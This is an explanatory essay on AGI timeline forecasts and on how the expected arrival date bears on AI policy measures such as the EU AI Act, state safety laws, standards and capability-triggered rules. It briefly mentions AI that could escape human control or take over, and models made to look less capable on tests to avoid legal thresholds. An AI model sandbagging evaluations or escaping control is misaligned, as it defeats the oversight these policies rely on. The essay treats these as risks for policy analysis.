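*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the summary of an interview recorded in July, gives reasons for a forecast of roughly this shape. Early growth in computing power came partly from companies spending more and shifting existing chip capacity to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. Ord thinks that if scaling up has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, such AI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. The chance of arrival in any one year could therefore be fairly high for a while and then drop, leaving a long tail of later dates.

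For such a forecaster, the same change in the median can mean quite different things:

| What the forecaster learns | Chance within 5 years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 2060 |
| Today's methods are more promising, and their chance of being enough rises from 20% to 40% | 20% | 2051 |
| A new idea would come sooner, and the median wait in that case falls from 40 years to 29 | 10% | 2051 |

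Both pieces of news bring the median forward by nine years, from 2060 to 2051. The news about today's methods doubles the chance that a government has to deal with human-level AI by 2031, while the news about new ideas leaves that chance unchanged. Someone who read only a headline about the median couldn't tell whether the chance of early arrival had changed.

The proportionality rule does not apply here, because it assumes the whole forecast stretches or shrinks together. It is still a good first guess for a forecaster who has simply decided that progress is faster or slower than she thought.

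### Planning with the whole forecast

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should hold a broad timeline for transformative AI rather than a short or long one. He defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) runs from three to a hundred years away.

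Ord gives two reasons for keeping a forecast broad. The first is that well-informed people persistently disagree about the date. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally expert peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Many of those peers also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can fully assess. The second reason is that the forecasters on each side are uncertain. In March, even Kokotajlo, whose single most likely year was 2028, gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a one in ten chance that it would take more than 25 years.

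On this view, much of the public argument is between people describing different parts of similar forecasts. With a median of 2036 and *s* = 1, the chance of arrival is 11% within three years and 26% in ten to twenty years. One person can fairly warn that AI might transform the world within three years, while another insists that ten to twenty years is more likely.

Ord uses American presidential terms to show what a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for arrival in the next term, the most likely period, would probably be wrong. It would be unprotected if AI came earlier and would pass up slow projects that might help if AI came late.

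Uncertainty about timelines does not justify planning for whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Governments also can't wait for the experts to agree, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun, when only hurried and blunt responses are left.

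But longer projects can still be worthwhile when there is a sizeable chance of early arrival. Ord reckons that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. On his forecast, there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, which removes about a fifth of the book's expected value. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chance is about 58% under the model with *s* = 1.1, and the book would lose more than half its expected value. People who agree to plan with a broad forecast can therefore still disagree about how much a long project is worth.

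A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts that forecasts should be broad, but gives a chance of about 25% that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Those numbers imply a spread of about 1.0, close to Ord's early side. The commenter also doubts that deferring to other experts makes much difference, because it widens the forecast and moves the median somewhat later but also raises the probability of very early dates. This forecast and Ord's concern different milestones, so they are not directly comparable, but a forecast can be broad whether its five-year chance is 20% or 50%.

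If the shape matters this much, people who publish forecasts should give more than the median. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve, such as the years in which the chance reaches 20% and 80%. A reader of Ord's essay suggested giving the years for 25%, 50% and 75%. For a general audience, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is easy to understand, but a planner needs to know whether "cannot rule out" means 2% or 40%.

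### When a broad forecast should move and doesn't

A broad forecast can also hide a failure to update. An interval of three to a hundred years will contain the true date in most plausible futures, so the forecaster rarely has to admit a mistake. The interval can also look much the same before and after strong new evidence.

Suppose Ord saw a result that was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives within five years as if it arrives later. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, his odds of early arrival should triple from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the chance from 20% to 43%. His 80% interval would change only from 3–100 years to roughly 2–70. Someone who heard only the interval would barely notice a change that should matter greatly to a government, and would not notice if Ord had failed to update his odds.

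The passage of time creates a similar problem. Take a forecaster with a median of 2033 and *s* = 1 who learns nothing in the coming years except that AI has still not arrived. Each year she correctly discards the dates that have passed and rescales the rest. The time remaining until her median would be:

| At the end of | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.0 |
| 2029 | 6.0 |
| 2031 | 6.3 |
| 2036 | 7.5 |

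She would spend a decade saying that AI was six or seven years away without any error in her reasoning. Her answers would sound the same as those of someone repeating a comfortable number out of habit. To tell the two apart, a reader would need to know what other evidence had appeared and whether she had responded to it.

The vague milestone makes the forecast harder to grade. Another reader of the essay objected that people could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over from humanity, as they already do about AGI. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate the deadline for making AI safe. A stricter test, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, would lead to disputes about the last 1%, which has little to do with that deadline. A vague milestone is still a reasonable choice for deciding how to plan.

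None of this makes a narrow forecast better. It is easier to prove wrong, but that doesn't help a government that has relied on it. Forecasters can also revise a broad forecast, as Kokotajlo's repeated changes of date show. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord's median was still 2038 in July, with almost the same interval as in March. Four months is too short to call the lack of change stubborn, and METR's report on Anthropic didn't come out until November. To check whether forecasters are failing to update, a government could ask the same people every six months how likely a fixed milestone is to arrive within five years. It could also ask them in advance what evidence would make them double that probability.

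## Which policy measures depend on the date?

The date matters most for measures that take years to prepare or are expensive to keep in force. It matters little for measures that a government can introduce within a year or that already justify their cost with today's AI. Several well-known proposals have a mild version that makes sense on any forecast and a severe version that makes sense only if human-level AI is near.

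### Ready before arrival

A measure that a government starts now, with a lead time of *L* years, will be ready in time if human-level AI takes longer than *L* years to arrive. Under the lognormal model with *s* = 1 and a median *m* years away, the chance of this is P(*T* > *L*) = Φ(ln(*m*/*L*)). With a median of 2033, the chance of arrival within five years is 37%, so a testing office that needs five years to set up has a 63% chance of opening in time.

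| Median | Ready in 1 year | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 92% | 41% | 18% |
| 2033 | 97% | 63% | 36% |
| 2036 | 99% | 76% | 50% |
| 2060 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 89% |

Moving the median from 2036 to 2033 lowers the chance of being ready by one or two percentage points for the one-year measure, 12 for the five-year measure and 14 for the ten-year measure. Moving it from 2033 to 2030 lowers those chances by a further 6, 22 and 18 points. The ten-year measure loses fewer points than the five-year measure in the second shift only because its chance was already lower. It keeps half of its chance, while the five-year measure keeps about two thirds and the one-year measure keeps 94%. When the median is around 2060, a three-year shift changes even the ten-year measure's chance by less than two points. A different spread changes the sizes of these losses, but the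 one-year measure still loses least.

Whether the loss should change a decision depends on what the measure costs. Suppose it costs *C* and brings a benefit *B*, but only if it is ready before arrival. It is worth starting if

P(T > L) × B > C

To be worth starting, a ten-year measure must have a benefit of about 1.1 times its cost with a 2060 median, twice its cost with a 2036 median, 2.8 times with a 2033 median, and 5.6 times with a 2030 median. For a one-year measure, the required ratio never exceeds 1.1. The forecast can therefore affect whether a slow measure is worth starting, but a quick measure that is worthwhile with a 2060 median is nearly always worthwhile with a 2030 median.

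Treating arrival as a deadline is a simplification. An office that opens a year late may still do some good, and if it opens a week before arrival, its staff will have had no time to learn their jobs. If the government wants the office to have three years of practice first, the lead time becomes eight years, and the chance of success with a 2033 median falls from 63% to 45%. The rule also assumes that the measure doesn't change the arrival date, which is wrong for a law meant to slow AI development.

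### How long real measures take

The European Union's AI Act is a well-documented example of a slow measure. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, were to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, more than seven years after the Commission's proposal.

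The same institutions can act much faster, and postponing the duties took them only about eight months. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, according to the EU diplomatic service's notice *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, and the National Law Review reports that the delay entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amending law also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on that ban in May 2026, and it applies from December. Banning one clearly described practice takes much less preparation than imposing a set of duties on every company that sells AI for hiring.

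American states have written narrower laws with shorter lead times. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about eighteen months after the original vote. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

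Illinois followed in July 2026. Its act takes effect in January 2027, but the most demanding duty, a yearly independent audit, starts only in January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the gap gives developers time to build their compliance programmes. Illinois was able to move quickly because it modelled its act on the laws of California and New York.

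Technical standards show how long it takes to build expertise and agreement. The European standards bodies set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the AI Act.

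The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025, and most of the standards have also missed an extended deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports one published standard so far, which covers how companies manage quality. That standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

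Money alone would not have removed these delays. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee that the Council circulated, explains that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that participants from more than twenty countries have to agree on them, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Commission also has to review each finished standard before it gains legal force.

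The missing standards were one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. A measure can't be ready before the things it depends on, so a minister who considers only how long a law takes to pass will underestimate the measure's lead time. Illinois has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its audits need people who can judge whether an advanced model is safe, and somebody has to train them first.

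The table applies the lead-time rule to these cases, assuming a government starts the same process again at the end of 2026 and takes as long as before.

| Measure | Counted from | Lead time | Ready before arrival, 2033 median | 2030 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act takes effect | Signature, July 2026 | 6 months | Over 99% | 98% |
| Illinois yearly audits begin | Signature, July 2026 | 18 months | 94% | 84% |
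| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature's vote, June 2025 | 18 months | 94% | 84% |
| First standard for the EU AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | 3 years 5 months | 76% | 56% |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | 6 years 7 months | 52% | 31% |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | Proposal, April 2021 | 7 years 3 months | 48% | 27% |

The rows for the American laws understate how long those laws took by leaving out the months of drafting and lobbying before the vote or signature. Even if those months added a year, the laws would still be much faster than the EU's high-risk duties. They are also much narrower, covering a few large developers instead of thousands of companies in many industries.

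Work on standards for the most capable AI models has hardly begun. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models, the broad category that includes large language models. If it asked at the end of 2026 and the first standard took as long as before, that standard would have legal force in the spring of 2030. For now, the Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which is quicker to write and change than a standard but doesn't give them the same legal protection.

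A long process can also improve a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. If the EU had finished in a year, it would have had to amend the law soon after ChatGPT appeared.

### Which measures suit which dates

Incident reporting, better security at AI developers and independent evaluation of models are worth having whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2060. A reporting rule is quick to introduce and cheap to follow, and officials can learn from reports about today's models what to look for in later ones. In Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Better security matters on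 either date because a stolen model can do harm as soon as a thief has it.

Independent evaluation can provide much of its benefit before a testing organisation reaches full strength. A good organisation takes years to build, but its staff can start examining existing models in the first year. Sarma and colleagues add that skilled staff and ways of tracking AI progress don't depend on any particular technical design, so they keep their value even if human-level AI comes from a method nobody uses today. They also recommend steady support for research, computing infrastructure and training, because stopping and restarting long programmes each time the forecasts change wastes much of the money.

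Measures that impose a heavy burden every year are more worthwhile if human-level AI arrives soon. Suppose strict security rules slow a laboratory's research by 5%. If human-level AI arrives in four years, the rules will have delayed that research by about two and a half months. If it takes 34 years, the delay will be about twenty months, for much the same protection when it arrives. The laboratory is also more likely to relax the rules before they matter most if the wait is long. Detailed emergency plans lose value over time too, since a plan written for the models of 2027 may be useless for those of 2045.

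A treaty with inspectors, a full set of technical standards or a large workforce of trained safety specialists is worth more if AI arrives late, because it is then more likely to be ready. A late forecast isn't a reason to start late, though. A government whose median forecast is 2060 has an 89% chance of finishing a ten-year programme before AI arrives if it starts now. With a 2030 median the chance is 18%, but even that may justify the cost if the benefit is large enough. Forecasters with early medians have more reason to look for a quick substitute, such as a joint statement by a few governments instead of a treaty.

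Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers also makes more sense if the date is late. Sarma and colleagues think governments can time much of this help by watching wages, layoffs and productivity. But they warn that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration, so a government that waits for these signs needs to have that work done beforehand. If AI automated a broad range of office work very quickly, retraining might still not help much, because there might be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

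### Jack Clark's two lists

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sorted policy ideas in this way in March 2025, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter. He thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current American presidential term, but he was reluctant to recommend policies that would be a mistake if he was wrong. Until then he had argued only for "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

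- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- government monitoring of how AI is changing the economy
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- better security at the companies building the most advanced AI

Clark had begun to worry that AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026 or 2027, in which case he thought these actions would almost certainly be insufficient. He listed three more drastic ones that people might regret if AI took longer:

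- security so strict that it makes life unpleasant for a laboratory's staff
- compulsory testing of models by outsiders before release
- loud warnings about specific misuses of AI, perhaps with demonstrations

He did not say that governments should adopt the drastic measures. He worried that the first two would provoke a backlash, in addition to their direct cost, and he saw an early sign of this in the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Loud warnings carry other risks. People who hear about a danger that doesn't appear may ignore the next warning, and demonstrating a danger may give somebody the idea of causing it.

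The two lists differ largely in degree. Security appears on both, and compulsory outside testing is a stricter use of the evaluators he wanted to support in any case. Starting with the milder measures also makes the stricter ones quicker to introduce, because a government can't require independent tests until there are enough independent testers.

Of these measures, investment in chips and power least deserves the "no regret" label. More computing power could make human-level AI arrive sooner, and people who think society needs more time to prepare would regret that. Clark's company also needs chips and electricity, so it would benefit from the investment. Sarma and colleagues also support such investment regardless of when human-level AI arrives, but partly because they want the United States to keep its lead in AI, a goal other governments may not share.

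Since March 2025, legislators have made the most progress on independent evaluation. The Illinois audits will examine a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of each audit within thirty days. This is a large step towards what Clark wanted, but it applies in only one state.

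Illinois does not require outside testing before release. Developers there must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model's risks, but they do not have to involve any. A yearly audit may come months after a release. The EU's rules for high-risk AI come closer to requiring checks before sale, but they cover particular uses, such as hiring, and not every powerful model. The state laws deal with developers' safety and transparency, so they do not cover Clark's proposals for monitoring the economy and for chips and power.

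New York's experience supports his concern about backlash. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor objected that the version of the RAISE Act passed by the legislature would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final act as narrower and less punitive. Even so, two years after the veto of SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on advanced AI, though milder ones.

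A measure that is worth taking at any date can still need to start early. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, nearly three years after Clark published his lists and just after the period that worried him. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, the audits will start too late, even though they are the most widely accepted item on the cautious list.

### Would a narrower forecast help?

Some campaigners for a pause in developing the most advanced AI dispute that governments should want better forecasts, even if some measures depend on the date. They argue that the risk has clearly been too high for years, so the urgent work is to get governments to respond, and that a plan which has to change with every new forecast is too fragile. They think a pause makes sense whether AI is three years away or ten. Forecasts will stay uncertain whatever anyone does, so any sensible plan has to work across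 a wide range of dates.

They also think that timelines lead people to abandon good projects. Someone whose project would do the most good in 2029 may drop it after reading an early forecast, spend months looking for a faster project, and end up with a worse one. This is a mistake if the original project would do some good every year until then, or if there is a fair chance that AI arrives later. With a 2030 median, the model gives a 61% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by the end of 2029.

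Others reply that the date determines who will make the important decisions. An adviser who expects human-level AI before January 2029 should concentrate on the present American administration and the people it trusts. One who expects it in the 2040s cannot know which party will be in power, and may do better to train officials or support research that outlasts several governments. The date also affects how closely the decisive AI systems will resemble today's, and so how much a government should spend on safety techniques designed for current models.

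A small change in the median can affect how much it matters to work with the present administration. Under the model, a median of 2033 implies an 11% chance that human-level AI arrives before the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029, while a median of 2030 implies a 25% chance. The earlier median strengthens the case for working with the present administration, although a later administration would probably still be in office when human-level AI arrives.

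Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two. They recommend preparing for a range of dates, and consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 to be of "limited operational consequence". They wrote that early in 2026, as a comment on forecasters who had moved their dates later. Seen from the end of 2026, with medians this close, the lead-time rule gives a different answer for many measures:

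| Lead time | 2027 median | 2030 median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1 year | 50% | 92% |
| 5 years | 5% | 41% |
| 10 years | 1% | 18% |

The difference between a 2027 and a 2030 median forecast matters little for an emergency order that takes three months, which will probably be ready in time on either forecast. It also matters fairly little for a ten-year programme, which will probably be late on both. But it matters a great deal for laws and institutions that take between one and five years. A government with a 2027 median might reasonably give up on a new testing office and lend staff to an existing one, while a government with a 2030 median might build it.

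How precise a forecast needs to be therefore depends on the policy decision. Moving the median from 2033 to 2034 raises the chance that a treaty needing ten years' work will be ready in time only from 36% to 41%, which would rarely change whether a government should negotiate it. A median of 2060 would raise the chance to 89%. Research that can distinguish a few years from a few decades is worth funding, but monthly adjustments to a forecast for the 2030s will seldom change what a government ought to do.

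The campaigners are right that the date doesn't matter for measures that are justified on every plausible forecast, but a pause may not be one of them. Some people who would support a pause at the critical moment fear that demanding one too early would use up political goodwill. Others reply that campaigns gain influence by winning, and that the public needs time to get used to the idea. If the first group is right, the best time for a pause depends on when AI begins to improve very quickly, so supporters need some estimate of when that will happen.

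Better forecasting can help even a government that plans for every date. Sarma and colleagues argue that it helps officials see which developments to watch and when to reconsider a policy. They also want forecasters to say how the outcome would change under different policies, because a minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether her actions would change that chance.

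### Rules that wait for a capability

A government that doesn't trust any forecast can tie a rule to what AI can do instead of to a date. For example, it might require strict testing once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. The leading laboratories' own safety frameworks already work this way, requiring stronger protections for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. This approach avoids imposing severe measures during decades when they turn out to be unnecessary.

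Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach mainly for security and safety. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if the company never sells it, so they want evaluators to have access before release. This access matters more if companies keep their best research models for internal use. Illinois has made a start by requiring developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

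A capability trigger doesn't remove the problem of lead time. The interval between the trigger and the danger has to be longer than the time the measure takes to work. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, the warning time is

warning time = d × log₂(length at danger / length at trigger)

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink late forecasts if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. If the trigger is two weeks of human work (about 80 hours) and the danger comes when AI can do a year's work (about 2,000 hours), the length of task AI can complete would have to double about 4.6 times in between. A government would have about 32 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured for 2019 to 2024, or about 19 months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo now uses.

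Both thresholds are illustrative, but comparing them with real lead times is useful. Illinois needed 18 months from signing its law to the first audits, so a similar law could just about be ready in 19 months if the legislature passed it at once. The first EU standard took 41 months from the Commission's request. If AI also sped up its own development, the warning would be shorter still. A government therefore has to pass the law, hire the testers and agree the procedure beforehand, so that the rule can take effect as soon as the threshold is reached.

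The trigger is also only as reliable as the test it uses. Redwood Research estimates that AI can handle software tasks 40 to 60 times as long when they are especially easy to check as when they are ordinary work at AI companies. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, a trigger based on the easily checked tasks would go off almost two years before one based on ordinary work. That gap is longer than the 19 months of warning.

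Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores rise. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, and many later models have scored in the high 80s. A law with a threshold of 88% on that exam would now separate models by differences too small to mean much. Some scores may also reflect familiarity with the questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers hid one of the answer options and GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training.

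Companies can influence the results too. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one of its Llama 4 models in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one it released. So far, companies have mostly had reasons to make their models look better. A legal threshold would give them a reason to make a model look less capable, and methods designed to catch inflated scores may not catch that. Secret test questions and evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money would help with both problems.

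Because of such failures, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, and would rather have officials follow several indicators and judge them together. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Experts usually dispute what a result means when it appears, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

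Having officials judge whether AI has crossed the line avoids tying the law to one bad test, but it takes time. If they argue for six months, they use up almost a third of a 19-month warning. A company that wants to avoid the rule can also find an expert to say that the evidence is unclear.

Policymakers can limit the damage by combining a capability trigger with a fixed date, so that the rule applies at whichever comes first. Officials could apply the rule early if AI advanced quickly, and a failed test could delay it only until the fixed date. Illinois's audits will begin in January 2028 regardless of benchmark results. A fixed date can still be too late, and legislators can move it, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI less than a week before they were due to apply.

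## Does a mid-century forecast justify waiting?

A median around 2060 is a good reason to postpone rules that are expensive, hard to undo and suited to only one kind of AI. It is a much weaker reason to postpone slow preparations, such as training the people who would enforce those rules. Under the lognormal model, putting off a five-year project until the end of 2031 adds about eight percentage points to the chance that human-level AI arrives before the project is finished. With a 2033 median, the same delay adds 27 points. Whether an eight-point increase is acceptable depends on what a government would gain by waiting, and people who share a forecast can disagree sharply about that.

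### The asteroid and the planet Mars

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known argument for starting decades ahead. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. People would start looking for a way to stop it at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another version from his book *Human Compatible*, in which an alien civilisation emails to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

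Russell argues that the right time to start preparing for superintelligent AI depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger comes. He was answering the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worry about such AI to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell thinks the comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend vast sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to settle Mars that ignored what the settlers would breathe.

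The asteroid analogy is weak because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass, so engineers know what they have to deflect, but nobody knows what form human-level AI would take in 2060. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a parallel with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial society but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Ng's comparison is more persuasive if it rests on this ignorance as well as on how far off the problem is, since a planner can do little about overcrowding in a city that nobody has designed.

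This objection limits what people can prepare, but it doesn't justify preparing nothing. The alien story is closer to the real situation, because humanity would know almost nothing about the visitors, yet it could still build telescopes and agree on who would speak for the Earth. Waiting is riskier with AI than with Russell's asteroid, because AI could arrive well before its median year, while the asteroid cannot come before 2069. But the asteroid is certain to arrive, and the LEAP experts saw a one in five chance that AGI would not arrive this century.

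Technical safety research would lose the most value if the form of AI changed. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, neither large language models nor transformers, the design they rely on, existed. In 2019, for example, Russell located the danger in machines that pursue a fixed objective specified by people. Developers still train language models with reward signals, but the models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and it isn't obvious how much of his diagnosis applies to them.

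Other early work remained useful after the change. Ord recalls that when he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. Dafoe was able to start building it without foreseeing ChatGPT. This is one success chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that investing early in people and institutions is safer than investing early in techniques for a particular kind of machine.

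### When "long" timelines became short

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases her argument in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) on how far forecasts have moved. Before ChatGPT, she writes, people with "short" timelines said that extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years. They said work should begin immediately on safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because these might take just as long. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign of such AI in the next thirty years, and preferred to deal with existing problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

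Toner considers both positions sensible, given when each side expected human-level AI. But Ord, summarising her argument, says that many prominent supporters of long timelines now expect it in ten or twenty years. The other side once gave that same forecast as its reason for starting. Toner calls the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "jarring" in her subtitle.

One of her examples shows how far the standard has shifted. A 2016 Open Philanthropy post used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. The LEAP experts, who count as cautious today, gave AGI about a 20% overall chance of arriving within thirteen years. The milestones differ, but many sceptics now assume a stronger claim than the one the post defended.

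A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's post objects that timelines have become short only among people in tech. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledges that the physicists may not be familiar with the latest AI, but says people in tech may not know how hard physics is.

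Someone whose median forecast for human-level AI is 2060 can also say that Toner's argument doesn't apply to her. It shows that anyone who expects human-level AI in the 2030s should already be preparing, but she expects it in 34 years, which is still more time than the old "short" camp thought it had. To persuade her, Toner's side has to rely on the chance that it comes much earlier than her median.

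### Harm that nobody can undo

The strongest reason to act before the evidence is complete is that acting too early is easier to correct than acting too late. A government that opens a testing office twenty years too soon wastes money, but it can close the office. If a government is unprepared for AI that escapes human control or helps somebody start a pandemic, the damage may be irreparable.

Waiting for a failure and then fixing the cause works well when the failure is survivable. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a good example of regulating a new use of technology when the need appears. But prices had largely recovered the same day, so regulators could learn from the crash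 without much lasting harm.

Restrictions can also do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed these policies, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the government had succeeded, it would have held back a technology that now protects almost everyone. Still, these policies could be undone, unlike a large enough catastrophe.

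Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* raises a different problem with acting on the fear of irreversible harm. The precautionary principle holds that governments should prevent potentially catastrophic harm even without scientific certainty. But because the principle is meant for risks that are poorly understood, it gives little guidance on what to regulate. Strict rules may also drive AI development to countries with less oversight.

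### What a government could learn by waiting

A new technology is easiest to steer while few people depend on it, but that is also when people understand it least. By the time its effects are clear, companies have built products around it, customers rely on them, and it is hard to change course. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called **Collingridge's dilemma**. Winter and Bullock write that acting too early on AI risks making badly designed rules permanent, while waiting too long risks losing the chance to govern it in any meaningful way.

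Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how early rules can lock in the wrong design. A law may label all AI used in hiring or insurance "high-risk", although one program in those industries decides who gets a job and another only turns scanned forms into text. The risk may vary more within an industry than between industries. Another law may separate fully automated decisions from all others. A company that invents a good way for people to supervise thousands of automated decisions would face the same burden as a company with no supervision, so companies would have little reason to develop such methods. Neither example is an argument against having rules, as both authors say. A review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, adds that their caution does not apply to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes.

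A government that commits itself too soon loses what economists call **option value**, the worth of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose a safety rule will be worth 100 units if it suits the AI that eventually arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. A rule written today has an 80% chance of suiting it, so its expected worth is 80 units. If five more years of research would let the government write a rule that is certain to suit it, that rule would be worth 100 units. The option value of waiting is then 20 units, provided that AI doesn't arrive first.

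The same reasoning can favour starting early. A government can choose strict testing in 2035 only if it has trained testers by then, so deciding not to train them also removes an option. Option value therefore supports delaying commitments that are hard to reverse while starting the work that makes later commitments possible.

Winter and Bullock build their proposal on this distinction. They want governments to prepare to regulate by collecting information from AI developers, protecting whistleblowers, developing the ability to test models before release, and writing legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They would avoid heavy regulation until the need is clear. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

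Winter and Bullock's case for early spending rests on five assumptions, including a "real possibility" of transformative AI within about ten years and long lead times for building competent institutions. The case does not require an early median forecast. With a 2060 median, the model gives an 11% chance of arrival within ten years, which most planners would call a real possibility if the stakes were as high as Winter and Bullock think. LawAI, the legal research institute behind the proposal, adds that the systems' capabilities are also uncertain, so the early spending should go to institutions that can adapt.

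Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that almost anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. Nearly every proposal would meet that standard, so it would not help anyone choose between them. Governments also cannot assume that preparatory powers will stay preparatory. An agency that collects reports from developers can later place further demands on them, whether or not the danger has grown. Regular reviews by a legislature with the power to end the programme would make the promise of reversibility more believable.

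### Resilience in place of restriction

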